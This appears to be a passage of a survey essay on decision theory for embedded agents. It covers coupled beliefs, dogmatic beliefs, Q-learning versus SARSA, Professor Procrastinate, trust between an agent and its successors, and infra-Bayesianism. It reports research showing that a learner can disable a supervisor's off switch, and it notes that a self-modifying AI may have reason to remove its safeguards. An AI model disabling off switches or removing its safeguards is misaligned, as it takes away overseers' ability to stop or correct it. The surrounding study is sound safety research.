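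An agent can infer from matching moves that it probably faces a copy. Meulemans and colleagues also consider two identical agents that play many rounds, each caring only about the current round. Suppose they start only 40 per cent confident that they are copies. Cooperating is then worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6, so both defect. Seeing that their moves match makes them more confident that they are copies. If half of the policies they consider would have defected in the first round, their confidence rises to (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 57 per cent. Cooperating is worth more than defecting when confidence is above one half, so both cooperate from the second round on.

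The result depends on the agents' initial beliefs. If they give a weight of 0.3 to policies that keep defecting as long as the other player does, then to cooperate they need to start at least 23 per cent confident that they are copies. Below that, they never cooperate, because two unrelated players who always defect can explain every round of mutual defection.

### Can uncertainty about one's policy replace logical counterfactuals?

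In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent had to work out what would follow if a deterministic program returned something that it doesn't return. An agent with beliefs about universes can avoid this question because it is unsure which program it is running. "If I take the $10" then refers to the universes on its list in which it takes the $10, and none of these is logically impossible. Meulemans and colleagues write that their agents "act as if their actions decide which universe they live in".

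This suggests that an agent that is uncertain about its own policy doesn't need a theory of logical counterfactuals. The two bills are a good test. Suppose the agent considers three universes, with invented weights:

- It takes the $5 and has $5 (0.98).
- It takes the $10 and has $10 (0.005).
- It takes the $10 and has nothing (0.015).

The value of taking the $10 is now defined, and the agent needs no proofs about its own code, so the problem from Löb's theorem doesn't arise. But the value is $10 × 0.005/0.02 = $2.50, so the agent takes the $5. If the last two weights were swapped, the value would be $7.50 and the agent would take the $10. Taking the $5 repeatedly doesn't help the agent tell which universe it is in, because the weights of two universes change in the same proportion if they agree on everything up to now and differ only in what taking the $10 would bring.

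A preference for simple universes should help, since it takes extra instructions to make a $10 bill worthless only when this agent picks it up. But simplicity depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can give AIXI false beliefs of this kind.

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a harder test because the agent eventually becomes certain of its own action. Meulemans and colleagues treat certainty as the limit of a sequence of beliefs in which every action has positive probability. They let the probability of the untaken actions shrink to zero and keep the conditional probabilities that the sequence approaches. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. However small ε becomes, the agent expects the other player to choose the same action it does, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting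 is worth 1.

But an agent can reach the same certainty another way. Suppose it gives probability ε to the outcome where it defects and the other player cooperates. As ε shrinks, this agent also becomes certain of mutual cooperation, but it expects to get 3 if it defects. The two agents agree about what will happen, yet one should cooperate and the other should defect, because they have different beliefs about what would happen if they defected, even though both give defecting probability zero.

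So an agent that is uncertain about its own policy can assign a value to an action it doesn't take, but that value may be wrong. The agent's initial beliefs now have to supply the information that a theory of counterfactuals was meant to provide. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this in another part of their theory, where they consider whether the agents' behaviour is best given the true environment and everyone's actual policies. There, a separate probability distribution specifies how the agents' policies depend on one another. This distribution is supplied from outside, for instance by a designer who knows that the agents are copies.

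### Beliefs that punish every deviation

A false belief about the $10 is an example of a much more general problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies its agents follow, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy look best and that experience never contradicts.

Such beliefs, called dogmatic beliefs, are easy to construct. The agent gives nearly all the weight to a universe in which it follows the policy and receives the reward it would really receive. It spreads the rest over universes in which it departs from the policy at some point and receives no reward from then on. Departing would therefore make the agent certain that it is in one of the bad universes, so it never departs. As the weight on those universes shrinks to zero, the agent's forecast of what will actually happen becomes exactly right.

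This resembles the 5-and-10 problem, since in both cases the agent never tests the belief that stops it from acting. But the proof-based agent derives its belief about the $10 from its own code, while a dogmatic agent starts with its belief, and nothing in its reasoning forces it to. The dogmatic agent is more like the logical inductor with one wealthy trader, whose starting money corresponds to the initial weight. The chicken rule doesn't help a dogmatic agent either, because it always leaves every action a small chance.

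Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents can also fall into the trap without treating their actions as evidence. Such an agent believes that departing from its policy would cause a disaster, whereas an agent with coupled beliefs takes the departure as a sign of one.

But coupling can create the trap in some places where it otherwise couldn't occur. Suppose the agent knows the rules of a repeated game. In each round it can take $5, or try for $10, which it gets if a partner says yes at the same moment. The partner has said yes every time. An agent that treats the partner's simultaneous move as independent of its own will try for the $10. An agent with coupled beliefs may think that the partner says yes only in universes where the agent takes the $5, so it keeps taking the $5. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that, in repeated games with known payoffs and visible moves, agents without coupled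 beliefs can settle only into behaviour that would also be an equilibrium if everyone's beliefs were correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this does not hold for agents with coupled beliefs.

They conclude that agents need to explore. An agent with broad beliefs already explores to some extent, because information can be worth having, unless it expects a catastrophe. They suggest adapting stronger methods such as Thompson sampling, but leave this for future work. This may be difficult, because exploring can destroy the coupling that the agents benefit from. If one twin defects at random while the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and learns that defecting is advantageous, as happened to the logical inductor that explored.

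### The causal theorist's objection

Everitt and colleagues give a common argument against treating one's own choice as evidence. An action under my direct control should not change my beliefs about things it can't affect. Whether I have the parasite was settled before the kitten arrived, and leaving the kitten alone won't cure me. The reply is that if infected agents choose differently from healthy ones, my choice is evidence about whether I'm infected, even if it has no effect on the infection.

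Suppose that every agent meets a kitten, with the figures above and no doctor. For an agent that conditions, leaving the kitten alone is worth −2 and petting it is worth −7. For an agent that intervenes, leaving it alone is worth −5 and petting it is worth −4. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, the conditioning agent loses here because it gives up the pleasure of petting the kitten and is no healthier for it, and the intervening agent loses in Newcomb's problem. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer. A causal theorist can reject the standard, since the agents in Newcomb's problem face boxes with different contents.

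The objection seems right about the kitten but weaker about the twin. The parasite influences the agent's actions without running the agent's reasoning. The twin does run it, so any reasoning that convinces the agent also convinces the twin. Everitt and colleagues admit that the causal graphs they use can't represent this connection. A causal theorist can insist that the twin's move is already fixed, or at least out of reach, and that defecting gains 1 whatever that move is. But if the agent is certain that it faces an exact copy, it can also be certain that it will never get the 3 for defecting while the twin cooperates.

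Intervening also requires deciding what counts as a hidden fact. Everitt and colleagues show that one can rewrite any model so that all its uncertainty is about chance events rather than hidden facts. This doesn't change any probability that the agent could check, or the choices of either conditioning agent. But the intervening agent now chooses like the one that conditions on its next action. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for which version of the model is right.

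An agent that intervenes can even learn to cooperate with its twin, if one of its hypotheses is that the other player copies its move. Meulemans and colleagues show that this agent needs about as much initial confidence in that hypothesis as the conditioning agent needs in the hypothesis that it has a twin. The copying hypothesis is false, because neither player's move causes the other's, but the agent never observes anything in the game that contradicts it.

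Coupled beliefs, on the other hand, don't distinguish a twin from a parasite. Both appear only as a correlation between actions and environments, and the agent may not learn the difference from experience. Suppose an agent that conditions on its next action meets a kitten every day. Each morning the agent has a new 50% chance of being infected, and each evening it gets a test result. It leaves the kitten alone every time and finds that it is infected on half of the days. It learns that leaving the kitten alone is no sign of health and lowers its estimate of that action's value from −2 to −5. But it has never petted a kitten, so it still expects −7 from doing so, when the true value is −4.

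## Planning around later choices: assume the best, predict them or trust them

Conditioning and intervening are ways of evaluating the action an agent is choosing now. If the agent will act again later, the value of this action also depends on what the agent will choose then. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action available, while Self-AIXI predicts what it will choose. An agent can also trust its later choices without predicting them, which may be its only option if its later self will understand more than it does now.

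### Ulysses and the sirens

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses Ulysses to introduce the problem. He has to sail past an island where sirens sing. If the crew ties him to the mast, he gets home with some humiliation. If he sails untied, he will hear the song and then either sail on or stay on the island for good. He would most like to sail untied and get home, and least like to stay. But he predicts that if he is untied, the song will change what he wants and he will stay.

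A naive chooser treats every path as open and sets off on the best one, so a naive Ulysses sails toward the Sirens untied and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser starts from the last choice, works out what he will do there, and then compares only the outcomes he would actually reach. If Ulysses reasons this way, he has himself tied to the mast.

Backward induction starts from the last choice and works back. It usually assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later point, which is a correct prediction if the agent reasons without error and its preferences stay the same. For Ulysses, the best choice by his present preferences is to sail on, but he will stay. The economist Robert Strotz studied planning under such changes of taste in the 1950s, as did Peter Hammond in the 1970s. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under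 which naive and sophisticated consumers make the same plan and never revise it, even though their tastes will change.

### Two routes past a cliff

An agent whose preferences never change can still fail to do what is best later, for instance because it sometimes moves at random. The standard example comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent walks across a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. According to R Documentation's *Cliff_walking*, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for falling off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start.

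Q-learning and SARSA are two methods of learning such a task by trial and error. Each keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a on square s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to a new square s′, the method moves its estimate some way towards a target:

Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′

SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent takes next

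Q-learning therefore values a square as if the agent will always act as well as possible from there. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) uses what the agent actually does. The online guide *Temporal Difference Learning* explains that, over many visits, SARSA's estimates come to reflect the agent's random moves as well as its deliberate ones. SARSA needs no separate self-model for this, because it learns the values directly from the agent's behaviour.

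The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. A route along the top of the grid takes 17. If the agent picks a direction at random one time in ten, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling at each step along the edge, because a quarter of the random moves there take it over the cliff. Over ten such steps, the chance of at least one fall is about 22 per cent, so the agent loses about 22 points on average, not counting the steps it takes to walk back. The longer route loses only 4 extra points. Q-learning still learns the route along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off while it trains. SARSA learns the longer route. Zhong, in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, programmed both methods and also found that SARSA tends to keep away from the edge.

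SARSA and Q-learning learn different values as well as different routes. UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) uses a smaller grid, in which an agent that moves at random a fifth of the time learns to avoid a penalty of 100. After 40 million iterations, SARSA's estimates are roughly half as high as Q-learning's.

Both methods can be right about the cliff, because they evaluate routes for different agents. If someone turns off the random moves after training, the agent that used Q-learning loses 13 points per walk and the one that used SARSA loses 17. If the random moves continue, SARSA's route is better. *Temporal Difference Learning* reports that both methods find the same policy when there are no random moves at all. Assuming the best is therefore a mistake only if the agent that carries out the plan is worse than assumed.

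### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers discuss the same choice using the example of a professor who puts things off. In the version from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986), an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting but not writing it is worth 0, and refusing is worth 5 because someone else will write a weaker review.

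If the professor assumes the best of himself, accepting is worth 10 and he accepts. If he assumes the worst, accepting is worth 0 and he refuses. If he predicts himself and gives probability p to writing the review, accepting is worth 10p, so he accepts only if p is above one half. In general, he should accept if

p > (refusing − not writing) / (writing − not writing)

where each word stands for the value of that outcome. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes:

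| Accept and write | Refuse | Accept and not write | Accept if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | −100 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Cohen and Timmerman defend this way of deciding in *Probabilism*, with the example of a doctor whose patient needs two injections. If the first injection alone would kill a patient who could otherwise live with the illness, it seems wrong for the doctor to begin unless she is likely to finish. If the patient will die tomorrow without treatment, it seems right for the doctor to begin even if she probably won't finish. They argue that there is no fact about what a free agent would do later, only a probability, and that what the agent ought to do now depends on the expected value. Their view of freedom is controversial, but the calculation doesn't depend on it, since an agent can be uncertain about its later acts even if the facts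 about them are fixed.

Most of the debate assumes that such facts exist. Suppose it is true that the professor wouldn't write the review if he accepted, although nothing would stop him. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he can perform. Actualists hold that he ought to refuse, because what would happen if he refused is better than what would happen if he accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) stresses that both sides can agree about what he is able to do. They disagree about whether his future failings affect what he ought to do now.

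### Does prediction excuse one's failings?

The main charge against actualism is that it excuses people too easily. The professor escapes a duty only because he is disposed to neglect it, and he would escape it even if that disposition came from an intention to neglect it. A more extreme example is a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, yet actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

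Actualists reply that ignoring the prediction is worse. If the professor accepts, as possibilists say he ought to, he won't write the review, which is the worst of the three outcomes. A friend who knew him well would advise him to refuse. Possibilists answer that good advice can be false. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. This answer explains the friend's advice but works less well for the professor's own reasoning, because he would have to believe he ought to accept while planning to refuse. Possibilists can also say that he has an unconditional duty to accept and a second duty to refuse given that he won't write the review.

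The charge is much weaker when nobody else is affected. Christopher Woodard's example is a woman who is afraid of flying and would never board the plane if she bought a ticket. If she saves her money, she isn't excusing herself from anything. Possibilism can be lenient too. Suppose a selfish man could spend this evening playing video games or reading about charity. He could give money away tomorrow in either case, but he will do so only if he reads. Possibilism permits him to play, since the best series of acts he can perform may include playing, while under actualism he should read.

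Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they accepted part of the charge. They held that the professor ought to refuse and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of why he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write after accepting, so he would have no duty to refuse. The drawback is that "he ought to accept and write" no longer implies "he ought to accept".

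Timmerman instead uses possibilism to say which acts are right and actualism to decide what to do. This seems the best answer for an agent that has to plan. The professor can use an honest estimate of p when he replies to the editor, and other people can still blame him for having such a low p. But if he always refuses, he will never find out whether the estimate was correct.

Prediction goes wrong when an agent applies it to something it is deciding now. Holly Smith, who devised the original Procrastinate case in 1978, also described a driver, Jones, in a tunnel behind a slow truck. Jones is about to change lanes without accelerating. Changing lanes will disrupt traffic, though less if she accelerates. Taking it as given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, and taking it as given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she does both, she will accelerate without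 changing lanes and hit the truck.

Some actualists avoid this result by counting as an option anything that the agent would do if she formed the right intention now. Jones can choose her lane and her speed together, so she shouldn't treat either as fixed. Similarly, if the professor can ensure that he writes the review by deciding now to write it, accepting is worth 10. He needs to estimate p only if no decision he makes today will reliably last until he has to write. This fits Levi's view that a deliberating agent may have credences about its later choices but not about the options it is choosing between.

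### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent can sometimes avoid such problems by being resolute, which means choosing the plan that looks best at the start and then carrying it out. This doesn't help Ulysses, because the song changes what he cares about. Defenders of resolute choice usually have in mind agents whose attitudes are stable but who don't maximise expected utility.

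The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 how common such preferences are. Suppose a woman draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Gamble A pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and gamble B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. Like many people, she prefers A, because a 33 per cent chance feels much like a 34 per cent chance and the prize is larger. But she would also take a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a small chance of nothing. Now suppose she will first learn whether her ticket is 34 or lower, and will choose between the gambles only if it is. Beforehand, the best plan is to choose A. If she then learns that her ticket is 34 or lower, B is certain to pay, so she prefers B.

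If she is naive, she plans to choose A and then chooses B. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and might pay someone to commit her to A. If she is resolute, she chooses A as planned. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't have this problem, because the 34 per cent chance of reaching the choice reduces the values of both gambles in the same proportion. Hammond proved more generally that, among sophisticated agents, only those that maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by conditioning can always carry out whichever plan looked best at the start.

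The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is hard to see how anyone could choose A while preferring B. If the woman cares about keeping to her plans, that should count as part of the outcome, and then she prefers A after all. If something has already settled that she will take A, she no longer has a choice to make.

The objection is strong for an agent whose preferences just summarize its choices, but weaker for a program written to store a plan and follow it. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box, neither of the conditioning agents looked, because each knew that it would take the extra $1,000 if it saw the million. A resolute agent could look, leave the $1,000 and expect $990,000. If it really is resolute, anyone who accurately predicts its later choice will also expect it to take one box. The argument is then about whether an agent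 can be resolute, and a sophisticated chooser needs to know whether it is.

### When the later self knows more

Predicting later acts works badly when they will depend on knowledge the agent doesn't yet have. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $10, and which one it is depends on whether a distant digit of π is odd or even. The agent can't calculate the digit now but will have time to do so before it chooses. For now, it gives each envelope a one-half chance of containing the money and a one-half chance of being the one it picks. If it treats these as independent, as an agent does when it keeps its self-model separate from its beliefs about the world, it values the later choice at $5. But it should expect $10, because it knows it will find out where the money is before it picks, even though it doesn't yet know which envelope it will pick.

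*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them never wants its later self to lose them. Demski and colleagues want to know which properties tile because an AI system may be able to rewrite itself, and its safeguards would be of little use if it had a reason to remove them. The agent that paid $300,000 for a contract to stop itself from taking both boxes didn't trust its later self, so causal decision theory doesn't tile in Newcomb's problem.

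To be useful, trust in a later self has to rest on general facts about how that self chooses, not on knowing in advance what it will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this a requirement, the Vingean Principle, in 2013.

### Why proof-based agents can't trust their successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that, as Fallenstein describes it, takes an action only if it has proved that the action will achieve its goal. Suppose this agent considers handing its work to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It would like to reason as follows:

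1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action achieves the goal.
2. So for any action the successor takes, there is a proof that it achieves the goal.
3. So that action achieves the goal.

The third step goes from "there is a proof" to "it is true". By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove that this step is valid for a given sentence only if it can prove the sentence itself. To approve the successor, the agent would therefore need its own proof that each action the successor might take would succeed. That defeats the purpose of having a successor that can work out things the agent hasn't.

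The agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms if it can prove from its own axioms that the weaker ones are sound. But that successor would need even weaker axioms for the agent it hands over to. Each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, even if the aim was to build something more capable.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities. This removes the obstacle but doesn't show that agents using probabilities will trust themselves.

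### What *Understanding Trust* proves

Demski and colleagues prove some first results of this kind, which they call sketches. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which judges an action by the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have given up the $10 on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because paying can only lose it money. A UDT agent pays, because the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 before the toss. Like a resolute agent, it does what it would have wanted to commit itself to, so it should not need commitments.

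One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its whole policy at once. Its theorem assumes that only outward behaviour affects how well a policy does. Suppose a robot can either rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will later press a green button, or only pretend to use the iron and then press the button anyway. The two policies look the same from outside, so they do equally well and the robot never has a reason to prefer rewiring itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already made every later decision, which leaves no later self for it to trust, and because no real agent could work out its response to everything in advance.

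The other version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time and can be unsure about the rest of its policy. This uncertainty can make it choose badly. Suppose it must choose twice between a red button and a green button, and someone erases its memory of the first press but tells it which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability g to pressing green the other time, regardless of what it presses now, the expected value is $10g for green and $5(1 − g) for red, so it presses red if g is below one third. An agent that expects to press red would gain by rewiring itself to press green both times.

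A first theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. Under this condition, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues admit that the condition comes close to assuming that the agent already thinks its decisions are good.

In their third theorem, the agent is certain that it will always take the action with the highest expected utility, but it needn't know which action that is. It also has what they call faith in its later maximising, which means, roughly, that it expects letting its later self pick the best action to turn out at least as well as fixing any particular action now. In the example with the envelopes, leaving the choice open is worth $10 and fixing either envelope is worth $5, so the agent leaves the choice open. If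 it thought it would get the calculation wrong 60 per cent of the time, leaving the choice open would be worth only $4, and it would rather fix an envelope now.

The third theorem still requires that the agent's separate choices don't work against one another, and that each modification changes only one response and doesn't trigger further modifications. Demski and colleagues think they could relax this last restriction, but not remove it completely for an agent that learns. Such an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

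Demski and colleagues also admit that the assumption of faith is rather strong. The agent doesn't need to know its later action, but its estimate of how well that action will turn out must be at least as high as it would be if it did. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem gives Professor Procrastinate no reason to trust himself, because it applies only to an agent that is certain it will follow its decision rule. He doubts that he will, so he still has to estimate p.

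A realistic agent would also be uncertain about the results of its own calculations. Demski and colleagues would like to represent this with something like a logical inductor, but UDT relies on early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They want an agent that acts as though it had updated on what it has since worked out, unless it has a good reason not to. This is hard even to state, because UDT needs a list of possible observations, and it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent changes its mind just by thinking for longer.

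## Worst-case assumptions about the agent's own policy

An agent that can neither predict its later choices nor trust them can still plan for the worst case. Professor Procrastinate would refuse the review because he'd assume that he would never write it. Two theories that develop this kind of caution are easy to confuse because both involve an adversary. In action-robust reinforcement learning, the adversary sometimes acts in the agent's place. In infra-Bayesianism, the agent always does what it chooses, and the adversary determines the environment's guess about the agent's policy.

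### When an adversary can take over

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, consider an agent that usually does what it intends. With probability α, an adversary acts instead and does whatever is worst for the agent. If π is the agent's policy and π̄ is the adversary's, the probability of action a in state s is:

(1 − α) × π(a | s) + α × π̄(a | s)

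The agent chooses π to get the highest expected reward, assuming the adversary will choose π̄ to make that reward as low as possible.

Suppose a robot can take a short path worth 10 or a long path worth 6. One wrong step on the short path sends it over a drop and leaves it with −100. The worst wrong step on the long path leaves it with 5. If α is 0.1, the short path is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and the long path is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. The robot therefore takes the long path. It would take the short path only if α were below about 0.037.

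Random slips are much less dangerous than an adversary's. If the robot moved at random one time in ten, and only one direction in four led over the drop, the short path would be worth 0.975 × 10 − 0.025 × 100 = 7.25, and the robot would take it. On the cliff from *Reinforcement Learning*, replacing random moves with adversarial ones would raise the chance of a fall over ten steps along the edge from 22 per cent to 65 per cent.

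The adversary stands for anything that might disturb the robot, such as a sudden push. A second version suits constant disturbances, such as a robot that is heavier than its designers expected. In this version, the adversary always mixes a little of its own action ā into the agent's action a, so the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αā. The agent may need to randomise here, whereas some deterministic policy is always optimal in the version with sudden pushes.

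Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots in both ways and then changed their weight or added random disturbances. In most of the tasks, both versions did better than the standard method, even with no disturbance. Training against sudden pushes did worse than the standard method at balancing a pole, perhaps because a strong adversary makes that task impossible. The adversary's interference also varied the robots' experience enough that they could learn without a separate exploration step.

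Each of these agents knows what it will try to do, and its only uncertainty about its own actions is whether the attempt will succeed.

### Learning when someone else can change the action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds a rule, P(a | π, s), to the usual description of an environment. The rule gives the probability of each action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. It can represent interference that isn't hostile, such as a safety constraint, a human supervisor, a damaged motor or exploration. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor checks what the agent would do in other states before letting it proceed.

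They work out what several learning methods do in such an environment. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they take every change into account. Q-learning assumes that later actions will be the best available, so it learns the policy that would be best if nobody changed anything. SARSA's estimates use the next action. If that means the action the policy selects, SARSA ignores changes, as Q-learning does. If it means the action that actually happens, SARSA allows for changes to later actions but not to the present one.

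That last method may never settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt describe an environment that replaces an action with a worse one only if the policy is certain to choose it. Every policy in that environment produces values by which some other policy is better, which is much the same problem that the man in Damascus faces.

Ignoring changes to its own actions can lead an agent to behave well or badly. In one test, the agent can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning goes for the whisky, while evolution strategies avoid it. In another test, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. Q-learning leaves the switch alone, while evolution strategies learn to disable it. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests only by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's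 interruption as a change to the agent's actions.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) reanalyses these environments with diagrams that show that the agent can't see the result of an override before it decides. It concludes that ignoring what one knows about possible overrides is, in general, suboptimal. Q-learning leaves the off switch alone because of an assumption built into its estimates, even though disabling the switch would earn more. A better learner might not make this assumption, so a designer can't count on this behaviour.

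### An agent too large for its own hypotheses

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that can't describe their world exactly. One reason they can't is the grain-of-truth problem. As Kosoy put it on the podcast AXRP (2021), the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space", and so is any environment that contains a predictor of the agent.

Kosoy and Appel allow hypotheses to be incomplete, rather than enlarging them until they include the agent, as a reflective oracle does. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s in which every second digit is 0 and the others follow no pattern that the agent could compute. The agent can represent "every second digit is 0" by the set of all probability distributions on which this is true. If it averaged over the set, it would also have a definite forecast for the other digits, which might be badly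 wrong.

Uncertainty of this kind, expressed as a set of distributions with no probabilities over the set, is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The agent deals with it by maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst expected utility is highest. It can still have ordinary probabilities w(H) for its hypotheses, each of which is now a set:

value of π = Σ w(H) × (lowest expected utility of π on any distribution in H)

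For example, suppose the agent knows only that an event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.45. A ticket that pays $10 if the event happens then has an expected value between $3 and $4.50. The worst case is $3 for a buyer and $4.50 for a seller, so the agent buys below $3, sells above $4.50 and does neither in between.

The formula contains no probability that the agent will follow π. An infra-Bayesian agent considers each policy in turn, so it can value taking the $10 bill without dividing by the probability that it will do so. In this respect it follows Spohn's rule.

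Maximin makes it harder to learn from observations. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it is in world A or world B and has no probabilities for them. On heads, a fair coin lets it choose between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 10 in A and nothing in B. On tails, it gets nothing in A and 10 in B. Before the toss, its plans are worth:

| Plan for heads | World A | World B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
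| Take the sure 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Take the gamble | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gamble is the better plan because it makes up for what the agent would lose on tails in world A. But if the coin lands heads and the agent then ignores tails, it compares a sure 4 with a worst case of 0 and abandons its plan. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution: the probability it assigned to what happened (here one half) and the value of what didn't happen (here 0 in world A and 5 in world B). The worst cases are then the same as before the toss, so the agent takes the gamble.

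### The Nirvana trick

An ordinary hypothesis in reinforcement learning gives the probability of each observation after each action. It can't refer to the agent's policy, so it can't specify that a predictor will guess that policy correctly. Kosoy and Appel get around this with the Nirvana trick. The agent considers a set of environments, one for each policy it might have, with that policy written in as the predictor's guess. If the agent ever departs from the guess, it goes to Nirvana, a state of infinite reward.

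In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers one environment for each guess:

| | The guess is one box | The guess is both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The adversary picks the environment and will never pick one in which the agent gets an infinite reward, so it has to predict the agent's choice correctly. Taking one box then guarantees $1,000,000 and taking both guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes one. Without the infinite reward for wrong predictions, the worst cases would be $0 for one box and $1,000 for both, and the agent would take both.

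The trick also works with the predictor that tosses a coin and asks for $10 on heads. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay, but the adversary guesses that it won't. The agent misses the $100 prize on tails, but on heads it pays, proves the guess wrong and reaches Nirvana. So the adversary must guess correctly, and the agent pays, as a UDT agent would.

The agent never gets evidence that a wrong guess leads to Nirvana, because the predictor is never wrong. The false belief that the $10 bill is worthless also goes untested, but it stops the agent from taking the bill. The belief in Nirvana does no such harm, because the worst case never includes an infinite reward.

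One could object that the trick simply assumes the predictor is always right. Kosoy told AXRP that infinite reward began as an ad hoc idea and that a cleaner version doesn't need to stipulate it. In that version, a wrong guess leads to an empty set of possible outcomes, which is how the theory represents an impossible event. The lowest value in an empty set counts as infinite, so the infinite reward follows from the mathematics. This makes the trick less arbitrary, but the hypothesis still assumes that wrong guesses are impossible. Kosoy's answer is that the agent can learn which hypothesis to use. If it plays such a game repeatedly, and this hypothesis is among those it started with, it will eventually do as well as the best policy against a correct predictor.

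### When a finite reward is not enough

In Newcomb's problem, a finite reward for a wrong guess is enough. If the reward were $2,000, taking one box would be worth at least $2,000 and taking both only $1,000 in the worst case. This works because the agent's choice always reveals a wrong guess. If a wrong guess has only a small chance of being revealed, a finite reward may be too small.

Suppose that both boxes are transparent and that the predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000. One time in a hundred, it does the opposite by mistake. The agent can take $500,000 instead of playing, but must decide before seeing the boxes. If it plays, it plans to take only the million if it sees it, and otherwise to take the $1,000. If the prediction is correct, this plan is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. If the prediction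 is wrong, the large box is usually empty, and the agent can refute the prediction only when the predictor fills the box by mistake. If R is the reward for refuting it, the plan is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × R.

If R is $10 million, that comes to $100,990, so the agent takes the $500,000 and misses a game worth almost twice as much. It plays only if R is above about $49.9 million. The rarer the mistakes, the larger R has to be, and only an infinite reward is enough for every mistake rate above zero. Delay also raises the R required, since with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward a hundred rounds away is worth about 1/38,000 of its size.

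If the predictor never makes mistakes, even an infinite reward doesn't help. The adversary can guess that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the million. The large box is then empty, the agent takes its $1,000, and nothing ever refutes the guess. Kosoy and Appel therefore limit their claims to problems where what happens can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. They call this condition pseudocausality.

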